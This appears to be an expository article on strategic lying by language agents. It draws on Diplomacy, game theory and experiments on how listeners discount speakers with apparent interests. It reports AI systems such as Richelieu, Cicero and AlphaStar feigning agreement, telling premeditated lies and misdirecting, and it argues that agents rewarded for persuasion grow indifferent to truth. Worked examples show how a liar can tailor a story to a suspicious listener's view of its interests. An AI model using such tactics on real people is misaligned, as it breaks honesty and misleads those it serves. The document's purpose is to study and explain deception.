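# Strategic lying by language agents and the role of perceived interests

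## What lying, misleading and perceived interest mean

Strategic lying is lying tailored to the listener. A listener who is on guard asks what the speaker stands to gain, and is less inclined to believe statements that would benefit the speaker if believed. One view of deception concludes that a speaker who wants to mislead such a listener has to reason about how the listener sees the speaker's interests. This view is relevant to artificial intelligence because systems built on language models now negotiate, play games that involve concealment, and try to change people's minds.

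*Richelieu* (2024) gives an example from a match of the board game Diplomacy in which an AI player, also called Richelieu, controlled Germany. England offered a ceasefire and an alliance against France. German units would help England attack Brest, on the French coast, and English fleets would then help Germany attack Spain and Portugal. A false offer would benefit England, because once German units had turned towards Brest, it could attack Belgium and Berlin. Richelieu pretended to accept, kept its units in Belgium, and privately told France that it was willing to stop fighting. England did attack Belgium, and the attack failed. The developers chose this one game to illustrate the system's skill, so it does not show how often suspicions like Richelieu's are right.

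Diplomacy is played largely through offers of this kind. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), seven players each run one of the great powers of pre-First World War Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet, and the first power to control 18 of them wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Each turn begins with public or private talks, in which players may say anything they wish and no agreement is binding. Players then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The rulebook uses a lie to illustrate a blocked move. The Russian player tells Germany that his army will leave Prussia but orders it to stay, so the German units that were to move up behind it are blocked.

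Economists call messages like these cheap talk. The sender gives up nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check them on arrival. Players still need one another's help to survive, and the quick-start rules from Renegade Game Studios treat lying as part of the game but describe Diplomacy as ultimately a game about building trust.

What Germany had to weigh can be put in numbers. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, split a deceptive offer into three quantities, using a function that estimates the future reward each player can expect from a given set of orders:

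- **Bait** is what the victim expects to gain by doing as the proposer asks instead of following its own plan, if the proposer keeps the promise.
- **Switch** is what the victim loses if it does as asked and the proposer betrays it, compared with a proposer who keeps the promise.
- **Edge** is what the proposer gains, while carrying out its real plan, from a victim who complies rather than one who does not.

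In the German case, the bait was Spain and Portugal, the switch was the danger to Belgium and Berlin, and the edge was whatever England would gain if they were exposed.

Wongkamjan and colleagues compute the edge with a program that has access to the whole board and both plans. A listener can only guess at it. Perceived interest is what the listener thinks the speaker stands to gain, which may differ from what the speaker wants. Even if England had meant every word, the German move would still have left Belgium open, and Germany would have had the same grounds for suspicion. Discounting is giving a statement less weight because the speaker seems to gain if it is believed. It is part of vigilance, the wider habit of adjusting trust to a speaker's competence and motives.

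### Lies and their neighbours

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner has lied, even though his statement was true and he misled nobody about the hiding place.

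Deception is intentionally causing or maintaining a belief the deceiver thinks is false, whether by lies, true statements, omissions or actions. Unlike lying, it has to succeed. A lie is still a lie if it deceives nobody, for example because the listener discounts it.

A true statement can deceive. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, yet if John concludes that she and Valentino did not meet, she has deceived him. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of AI play in Diplomacy, some of the game's top players deliberately deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

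Misdirection is deception that steers the target's attention or expectations away from what the deceiver is doing or wants. It may involve no words. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, which learned to distract opponents by sending forces to an area it did not intend to attack.

Broken promises are harder to classify because whether they were lies depends on what the speaker planned when making them. Suppose Italy promises France to stay out of Marseilles and attacks it that autumn. If Italy meant the promise and later changed its mind, it did not lie, though keeping quiet about the change may amount to deception by omission. If Italy already planned the attack, it told a premeditated lie, a false announcement that contradicts the speaker's private plan at the time. Park and colleagues find both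 patterns in the games of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system. Players write their orders after the talking is over, so telling the two apart requires a record of the plan at the time of the promise, which human players seldom leave but a computer program can log.

Some false statements are not meant to be believed. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" expects him to understand that the visit is inconvenient. Similarly, a negotiator who names his highest price does not expect to be believed when both sides know that the other routinely misstates his limit. On the traditional definition, neither the servant nor the negotiator lies. Some philosophers disagree and hold that asserting what one believes false is enough. The traditional definition is more useful for studying strategic lying, because only a speaker who hopes to be believed has to worry that listeners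 will discount what he says. False messages in Diplomacy generally still count as lies under this definition, because each player hopes that a particular neighbour will believe a particular message, even though everyone knows that players lie.

Speakers may also make a claim without caring whether it is true. The best-known analysis of this kind of speech is Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988). In his central anecdote, Fania Pascal, recovering from a tonsil operation, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad. On Frankfurt's reading, her offence was to describe her feeling without caring whether the description was accurate. He took this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

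A liar must keep track of the truth to steer the listener away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it and picks statements to suit a purpose. Those statements may still be true. Frankfurt compares them to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and is wrong only in how it was made. They can also be carefully worded, as in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. The bullshitter hides that they are choosing what to say by its effect on the listener, whether it is true or false. A plainer name for this attitude is indifference to truth.

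Indifferent speakers do not fit the definition of deception well, because they may not think the belief they cause is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Thomas Carson's looser definition, under which it is enough that the speaker does not believe the claim. Under that definition, a man who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe deceives a woman if he persuades her that it is safe when it is not.

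In ordinary speech, bluffing means feigning a strength or conviction one lacks. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), a formal logic of lying, defines it more narrowly. Someone who announces *p* is truthful if she believes *p*, lies if she believes *p* is false, and bluffs if she is uncertain. A Diplomacy player who warns Germany of a Russian attack is bluffing in this sense if she has no idea whether one is coming. But a speaker can be indifferent to the truth without being uncertain about it, as when she knows whether a statement is true but chooses it only because it will work.

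### Language agents and other minds

A language agent, such as Richelieu, is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by writing messages and taking actions. The definitions above all rely on belief and intention, and philosophers dispute whether language agents literally have either. Park and colleagues avoid the dispute by counting a system as deceptive when it systematically produces false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth.

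In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been in place.

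Ward and colleagues' main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. The target sees the signaller defend or retreat, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 point if it retreats and is attacked, and 2 if it defends and is not attacked. So it defends, and the target treats it as strong. Ward and colleagues class this as deception because the signaller acted to prevent the attack, and the target holds a false belief that the signaller does not share. On this account, it is not deception when an umpire honestly miscalls a ball or when a submarine's accurate message arrives garbled.

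Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them in prediction or planning. A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Germany's belief about whether Belgium is safe. A second-order belief is a belief about another's beliefs, such as England's belief about what Germany thinks England wants. A stock example from philosophy illustrates the difference. Sarah wants Andrew to believe, falsely, that a takeover of the chocolate maker Cadbury is coming. She knows that he distrusts her, so she has Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, tell him the story. To plan this, Sarah has to know what Andrew thinks about her as well as what he thinks about Cadbury.

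In Diplomacy, players know each other's interests, since every power wants supply centres, but are unsure of each other's plans. Hidden-role games conceal interests as well. A secret minority must pass as members of the majority, who try to identify them through discussion and voting. In Werewolf, werewolves kill villagers at night and join the village's debate by day over whom to expel. In Among Us, impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. In Avalon, players go on missions called quests. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-player version in which two Evil players know everyone's side and three Good players know only their own. Each round, a leader proposes a team, all players vote on it, and the team's members anonymously play pass or fail cards. A single fail card makes the quest fail, and the players then argue over who is to blame. The first side to win three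 quests wins the game. The full game adds special roles, including Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil and must hide that knowledge.

Listeners in such a game must guess which side a speaker is on before they can discount a self-serving statement. Saad and colleagues therefore have their investigator ask what a suspect wants others to believe, and why.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the claim about strategic lying breaks into five premises.

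1. Listeners discount statements that seem to serve the speaker.
2. In doing so they go by perceived interest, not real interest.
3. So a liar who ignores how its interests are perceived will choose lies that listeners discount.
4. An agent rewarded for changing minds will come to take this into account.
5. Nothing in that reward favours truth.

If all five hold, such an agent will choose its stories by how well they fit what listeners already believe about the world and about the agent itself. Whether a story is true will affect the choice only when being true helps.

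The argument applies to listeners who are on guard, and some are not. Van Ditmarsch recalls the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever lied. A man with $300 in his account tells the bank clerk that he has $800. Despite his obvious interest in being believed, she apologises for the mistake and pays him. Van Ditmarsch's logic also includes a sceptical listener, who rejects whatever contradicts his existing beliefs. This defence differs from discounting, which depends on who is speaking and why.

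If listeners go by appearances, as premise 2 says, they will also distrust a well-meaning speaker with a bad reputation. Such a speaker may even say something false in the hope that a distrustful hearer will infer the truth. Premise 3 has exceptions, since a careless liar can happen to tell a story that seems to go against his own interest. Premise 4 is a prediction about learning that depends on whether the agent meets wary listeners during training and whether the training can pick up what makes them wary. Under premise 5, the agent gets the same reward for changing a listener's mind whether its message was true or false. If truth persuades best, an agent trained this way may tell the truth most of the time, but it would still be indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense.

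The claim that misleading a guarded listener "requires reasoning" about perceived interest can mean two things. It may mean explicit thought, as when a language agent writes in a private plan that Germany will suspect designs on Belgium. Or it may mean only that the speaker's behaviour tracks the listener's view, so that the story changes when the listener's idea of the speaker's interests changes. A program could meet this behavioural standard after enough rewarded trials without writing out any reasoning. The behavioural standard is easier to test, but if every successful lie counted as proof that the liar had tracked the listener's view, the claim would be true by definition. More convincing evidence would be a change of story when only the perceived interest changes. Even this may leave room for doubt, since Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour does not always reveal what an agent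 believes or intends.

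## Why a speaker's apparent interest decides how far it is believed

Premises 1 and 2, on discounting and perceived interest, are about the listener. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and others may mislead them by accident or on purpose. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against this risk. A small calculation shows that discounting what people say when they stand to gain can be sound reasoning rather than mere prejudice.

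### A worked example

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Austria, which knows Russia's plans, warns Germany that Russia is about to attack. Before the warning, Germany thought the chance of an attack was 50%. It also thinks there is an 80% chance that Austria shares its interests and would give the warning only if it were true. Otherwise, Austria wants German armies to move east and would give the warning whatever Russia was planning.

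In 100 situations like this one, Austria is friendly in 80 and gives the warning only in the 40 where an attack is coming. In the other 20 it is hostile and always gives the warning, which is true in 10. Germany hears 60 warnings, of which 50 are true, so it should believe the warning with probability 50/60, or 0.83. If Germany instead puts the chance that Austria is friendly at only 20%, a friendly Austria gives 10 warnings, all true, and a hostile one gives 80, of which 40 are true. Germany should then believe the same warning with probability 50/90, or 0.56, barely above the 0.5 it started from.

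In general, let the listener give a claim X prior probability *q*, and let *p* be the probability that the speaker shares the listener's interests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(X given the claim) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)).

The second term in the denominator is the chance that X is false and the speaker is opposed, which is the only case in which the listener hears a false claim. If *p* is 1, this term is zero and the listener becomes certain of X. If *p* is 0, the result is *q*, so the claim does not change the listener's belief.

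The listener's prior belief matters as much as trust does, so a listener can end up more convinced of a likely claim from a speaker it distrusts than of an unlikely claim from one it trusts. If Germany had put the chance of a Russian attack at 0.1, a warning from a speaker it trusts at 0.8 would raise that only to 0.36. If it had started at 0.9, a warning from a speaker it trusts at 0.2 would raise that to 0.92.

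The formula does not include Austria's real interest, since *p* is Germany's estimate. In this sense premise 2 is close to a truism, because a listener who cannot see into the speaker's mind can judge only by appearances. A test is still needed to show whether belief follows appearances when they change but the speaker does not.

Suppose now that Austria says the opposite, that no attack is coming. In this model a hostile Austria never says so, because it wants Germany to fear Russia. Germany therefore concludes that Austria is friendly and the statement true, and becomes certain that it is safe, however little it trusted Austria beforehand. A lie is most convincing in this model when the listener has the speaker's interest backwards. If Austria has secretly joined Russia and wants the German border undefended, it can falsely say that no attack is coming, and Germany will believe it completely.

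A real listener would allow for some chance of a hidden interest, and so would not be certain. Suppose Germany thinks there is a 20% chance that Austria is friendly, a 75% chance that it wants Germany to fear Russia, and a 5% chance that it is working for Russia and would deny an attack whatever the truth. Austria's denial now brings Germany's belief that it is safe to 0.83 instead of 1. A warning would bring Germany's belief in an attack to only 0.56. The slight suspicion removes a good part of Austria's advantage, but Germany still believes Austria far more when it speaks against its apparent interest than when it speaks for it.

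People show a similar pattern. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read arguments that the justice system should have more power or less, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for more power, which would hurt people like him, than when he argued for less.

A statement also changes how far the listener trusts the speaker afterwards. In the Diplomacy example, the warning lowers Germany's trust in Austria from 0.8 to 0.67, or from 0.2 to 0.11, before Germany has found out whether it was true. A statement against apparent interest raises trust, and a speaker can use such statements to build trust over time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and can learn about them only from the speaker's conduct. A speaker becomes credible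 by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then gains by using that reputation to deceive the listener. Until then, an enemy may have good reason to behave like a friend, so the listener cannot be sure of a speaker's motives from a record of honesty.

### When cheap talk is credible

The calculation fixes in advance what a hostile speaker will say. But a clever speaker would adapt to the listener's suspicions, and a clever listener would expect this. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

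Even when talk has no direct consequences for the speaker, the speaker can have a reason to tell the truth, because listeners act on what they hear and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that some economists have missed this and wrongly concluded that nobody has a reason to be truthful. In its examples, a company called Rayco must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks either equally likely. If Sally is happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job either way because it pays better, she would claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

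Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. Sally's claim is self-signalling in the first case but not in the second. They suggest that a listener starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Honest speakers also lose out when they fail the test. With the payoffs in the second case, Rayco does best to give Sally the undemanding job when it learns nothing. If Sally is able, she and Rayco then both get 0, whereas she would get 2 and Rayco 1 if Rayco believed her. But a less able Sally would have said the same thing, so Rayco cannot tell whether she is able.

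A promise must also be self-committing, which means that the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believes it. Farrell and Rabin show how this differs from self-signalling with an example of two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis will want to keep the promise, because 9 is better than 8. But even if Artemis planned to hunt rabbits, she would want Calliope to believe the promise, because 8 is better than 7. The promise is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that Calliope should not believe it for this reason, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway. England's offer in the Richelieu game was not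 self-signalling either, because England gained from German trust whether or not it meant to keep its word.

A listener could also ignore everything the speaker says. The speaker then has no reason to say anything informative, which leaves the listener no reason to start listening. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists, even when interests agree perfectly. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd in those cases, because people who share a language do not treat plain words as noise. They also remark that people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests. That default trust limits how widely premise 1 applies.

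### How much a known bias leaves to say

Sally's two cases are extremes, in which her interests either match Rayco's or give her the same reason to claim high ability whatever the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between. In the standard version of their model, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener hears a message and chooses an action, also a number, and wants it to be as close as possible to the true one. The speaker wants the action to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, which both know. Sally might be in this position if she wanted Rayco to overestimate her ability enough to raise her salary, but not so much that Rayco gave her a job she could not do.

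In this game, the listener cannot rely on an exact figure from the speaker. If the listener took the figure at face value, the speaker would add *b* to it. If the listener subtracted *b*, the speaker would add 2*b*, and so on without end. Vaguer messages can be credible if the listener recognises only a few, such as "low" and "high". A speaker with a low number may then say "low", because "high" would exaggerate more than she wants.

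The speaker who sits exactly on the boundary between two intervals determines how wide they must be. The listener answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. A speaker on the boundary must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so her ideal action, which is *b* above the boundary, must lie halfway between them. This happens only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals, each 4*b* longer than the one below, they add up to 1 only if the lowest has length

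(1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*) / *N*.

Interval lengths must be positive, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be below 1. At *b* = 0.04 the speaker can have four distinguishable messages, since 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.04 is 0.96, but not five. The four intervals end at 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 and 1. At *b* = 0.12 there are only two messages, for numbers below and above 0.26. From *b* = 0.25 upwards there is only one, which conveys no information. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) repaired faulty steps in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

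The intervals are wider toward the top of the range, so a low claim, which goes against the speaker's interest, is more precise than a high one. At *b* = 0.12, "low" narrows the number down to about a quarter of the range and "high" to about three quarters. Austria had a stronger form of this advantage when it denied that an attack was coming.

In this equilibrium, the listener knows the speaker's bias and allows for it, so the listener's conclusion is correct but imprecise. The speaker cannot convey precise information, and she could mislead the listener only if the listener were wrong about her interest, or at least unsure of it.

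*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the speaker's role. Each model was given the number, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent a short message. The receiver was a statistical program that estimated the number from the message, after being trained on that model's other messages, paired with the true numbers. Eight models sent 39,569 messages in total.

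Left to themselves, the models stated the true number plus their bias rather than an interval. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. As a result, they revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The table shows information as a share of what full disclosure would convey, and omits Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

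| Bias *b* | Largest number of messages in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. They gained nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver learned to subtract the exaggeration. In the studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people playing laboratory versions of the game behave somewhat similarly. They convey less as interests diverge, but often more than the theory predicts.

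These results do not show that the models are honest by nature. When the experimenters told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four practically never did. So some models could produce the strategic answer but did not do so unprompted. That answer would also have served the sender poorly. The sender's loss is the squared distance between the receiver's action and the one the sender wants. At *b* = 0.12, the sender's average loss against this receiver is about 0.050 with the two-interval strategy and about 0.014 with transparent exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender. In games with public promises, by contrast, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports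 that models departed from the announcement assigned to them in 56.6% of scenarios.

The benchmark's receiver learned only how much too high the messages were. With enough past messages, a listener can correct for a steady bias without knowing the speaker's motives. Premise 1 matters most when a listener has no such record and must guess the bias from what the speaker seems to want.

### How people weigh a speaker's motives

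Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built a model of how people make that guess. Their listener assumes that the speaker cares partly about the listener's reward and partly about his own:

speaker's aim = *λ* × listener's reward + (1 − *λ*) × speaker's reward.

A speaker with *λ* = 0 is entirely selfish and one with *λ* = 1 is entirely altruistic. The listener infers why such a speaker might have made a recommendation. If a friend recommends a credit card and gets nothing for it, the most likely reason is that the card is good. But if a stranger gets a $1,000 bonus when the listener signs up, the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, which is then only weak evidence about the card, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

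Oktar and colleagues asked 77 adults in the United States to imagine a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner each recommending a card, for a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants became warier as the bonus grew, and trusted people more if they saw them as altruistic. For the stranger, ratings fell below the neutral point, which suggests that participants took the recommendation as a sign that the card might be bad.

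The Bayesian example cannot produce that last result, since at worst it leaves belief unchanged. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains a related reversal, in which a weak argument for a claim makes people believe the claim less. When listeners think a speaker is trying to persuade them, they expect the strongest evidence available, so they take weak evidence as a sign that there is probably nothing better. Weak evidence should therefore backfire only when listeners think the speaker wants to persuade them. In an experiment designed to test this, a model of a listener who reasons this way fitted the data better than the alternatives.

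*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested a fuller version of the credit-card model on 626 people and added stories about house purchases and medical prescriptions. The model's average predictions correlated with the average ratings at between 0.94 and 0.99. A cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from his perceived benevolence, explained the individual ratings about equally well. That rule would make a listener suspicious of any speaker who stood to gain.

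A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. In the credit-card story, for instance, the adviser and the new customer now split the bonus equally. Trust rose as the bonus grew, as the model predicted, whereas the crude rule predicts that it will still fall. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with average ratings in all three stories, while the rule's correlations were negative.

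People discount a statement that the speaker gains from their believing only when that gain could explain the statement even if acting on it would do them no good. A speaker who seems to share the listener's stake can be trusted more because of an incentive, whether or not the shared stake is real.

These findings concern imaginary advisers, and each participant rated the same adviser at all four bonus levels, which draws attention to the money. Watson and Morgan studied a real conflict of interest in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* Two participants answered the same questions in turn, and one could influence the other. When a competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice, participants were warier and the advice influenced them less.

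Asking about motives can help even when every statement is true. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A listener would find no errors in the report, but knowing who paid for it might prompt them to ask about the other patients. In one study that Oktar and colleagues review, people who learned of a scientist's links to lobbying interpreted his misleading evidence more accurately. Language models have trouble with this kind of caution. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested were highly susceptible to malicious advice.

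### One chatbot, two reputations

A good test of premise 2 would change a speaker's apparent interest without changing the speaker. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came close to this. Its 2,144 participants were people in the United States who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation about one such belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

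Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen. A second read a general notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political side they opposed. A fourth read the third group's warning and facts about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the party they opposed.

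The facts about Altman were true, but Republicans and Democrats read different ones, so he could appear to be on either side. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to many Democrats. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points (28% less) after the stronger warning and by 0.93 points after the milder one. DiGiuseppe and Robison also counted full reversals, in which a participant gave up the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view. Full reversals occurred in 34.4% of participants without a warning and 22.1% of those given the stronger one. The general notice that the chatbot might be biased had no detectable effect, unlike the warnings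 that it was biased against the participant's own side.

The experimenters assigned the warnings at random and gave ChatGPT the same instructions in every group, so a difference in the chatbot's aims cannot explain the results. This strongly supports premise 2. The support for premise 1 is weaker because the milder warning worked nearly as well as the stronger one. The milder warning alerted readers to a bias they could correct for, but it described the bias as an inadvertent result of skewed training data and did not suggest that anyone stood to gain.

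DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that people who distrusted the chatbot put less effort into the conversation or brushed its arguments aside. After the stronger warning, participants wrote more and argued back more. That looks more like defending their side than calmly giving a source less weight, as the Bayesian listener does.

Even the stronger warning left about 72% of the average effect intact, and more than a fifth of the people who read it still reversed their view, though each participant had only one short conversation with one chatbot. Because the chatbot was arguing truthfully for the economists' view, the warnings made it less effective at correcting mistakes. The experiment did not test how well such warnings would protect people from a chatbot that was free to lie. The experimenters also did not tell ChatGPT which warning a participant had read. Unless the participant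 mentioned it, the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to that person's suspicions, as a liar who heeded premise 3 would try to do.

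## How deeply a liar must reason about the listener's mind

Premise 3 is about the speaker. If listeners discount statements that seem to serve the speaker, a liar who ignores how listeners see its interests will often choose a story they doubt. How deeply the liar must reason about the listener's mind depends on how suspicious the listener is.

### One lie at three depths

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Austria wants to seize Munich, which a single German army occupies. Austria might draw that army away with a false warning of an attack elsewhere by England, France or Russia. From the board, Germany puts the chance of an attack at 5% for England, 40% for France and 50% for Russia. Germany also knows that Austria is at war with Russia and that Austria wants German help. It sees no reason for Austria to care about a German conflict with France or England.

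If Austria ignores what Germany thinks, it names England as the threat, because that story would draw the army furthest from Munich. If it models what Germany believes about the board, it sees that this story is far-fetched and names Russia, which Germany already fears most. If it also models what Germany thinks Austria wants, it realises that a warning about Russia will sound like a plea for help, and names France.

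The formula from the earlier Diplomacy example gives Germany's belief after each warning. A trusting Germany is sure that Austria shares its interests. A suspicious Germany considers whether Austria appears to have an interest in the warning, and puts the chance that Austria is friendly at 80% if the warning concerns England or France and 20% if it concerns Russia. A very suspicious Germany thinks Austria would deliberately choose a story that makes it look disinterested, so it puts the chance at zero whatever Austria says.

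| What Austria models | Attacker it names | Germany's belief beforehand | Trusting Germany | Suspicious Germany | Very suspicious Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Germany | England | 0.05 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| What Germany believes | Russia | 0.50 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| What Germany thinks Austria wants | France | 0.40 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Suppose Germany will move the army only if it thinks an attack is at least 60% likely. If Germany is trusting, every warning works, so Austria gains nothing from the extra thought. If Germany is suspicious, as in premise 3, only the French warning works, even though Germany had thought a French attack less likely than a Russian one. If Germany is very suspicious, every warning fails, and the French one leaves Germany less worried than the Russian one would, because Austria gave up some plausibility to look disinterested and Germany doesn't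 trust it any more for that.

The example also depends on Austria having a second story that would serve it equally well. If only a Russian threat could move the army, Austria would learn only that the lie will probably fail from knowing how Germany sees it.

A speaker may also model the listener's beliefs incorrectly. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch discusses, Anne and Bill each hold a whole number, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne lies and says that she knows Bill's number. If Bill had 1, as she thinks possible, he might believe her and conclude that she has 0, since a player with 0 would know that the other has 1. But Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has 2 or 4 and could not be sure of his number with either. The lie fails because Anne did not know that Bill could rule out her having 0.

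Second-order mistakes are mistakes about what the listener knows about the speaker. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes a game in which a red player can see a piece called the general. A certain move will give red away if a blue player knows this, but may look innocent otherwise. Red therefore has to consider what blue believes about red. The paper's agents go no deeper than this, because earlier research had found that further levels of reasoning brought limited benefit.

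### Lying to a declared enemy

Germany did not know Austria's real aim, but enemies at war usually know that the other side wants to mislead them. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models a simplified version of this story to explain why the Germans gave any weight to an easily faked message from an enemy, and why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, did not pretend to attack Normandy and land at Calais, which was the better prize.

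In the model, the Allies earn *a* if they attack Calais while the Germans defend Normandy, 1 if they attack Normandy while the Germans defend Calais, and nothing if the Germans defend the place they attack. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Crawford's numerical example sets *a* at 1.4. In the standard equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), or 0.42, and the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability. The Allies earn 0.58 on average. Their message conveys no information and the Germans ignore it, so the standard theory cannot explain how anyone was deceived.

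Crawford solves this by adding players who reason in a few simple steps, whom he calls Mortals. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed lies, and a receiver who expects a lie does the reverse of what the message suggests. A sender who expects that reversal tells the truth, and a receiver who expects the truth believes it. However many steps they take, Mortal senders all attack Calais and either lie or tell the truth about it, while Mortal receivers either believe the message or reverse it. A receiver who believes a message may therefore be naive or may have thought two steps further than one who reverses it.

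The other players, called Sophisticated, know how common each type is and choose the best response. Suppose the receivers are 45% believers, 15% inverters and 40% Sophisticated, and the senders are 60% liars, 20% truth-tellers and 20% Sophisticated.

A Sophisticated sender that announces Normandy and attacks Calais would fool only the believers and earn 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. If it announces Calais and attacks Normandy, both the believers and the Sophisticated receivers defend Calais, and it earns 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. It therefore attacks Normandy, the less valuable target, as the Allies did.

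The Sophisticated receiver knows that the message may be a trick, but it still defends Calais because its average loss is smaller that way. Only truth-tellers and Sophisticated senders announce Calais, and in this example they are equally common. If the receiver defends Calais, half the time the attack comes at Normandy and it loses 1, for an average loss of 0.5. If it defends Normandy, half the time the attack comes at Calais and it loses 1.4, for an average loss of 0.7.

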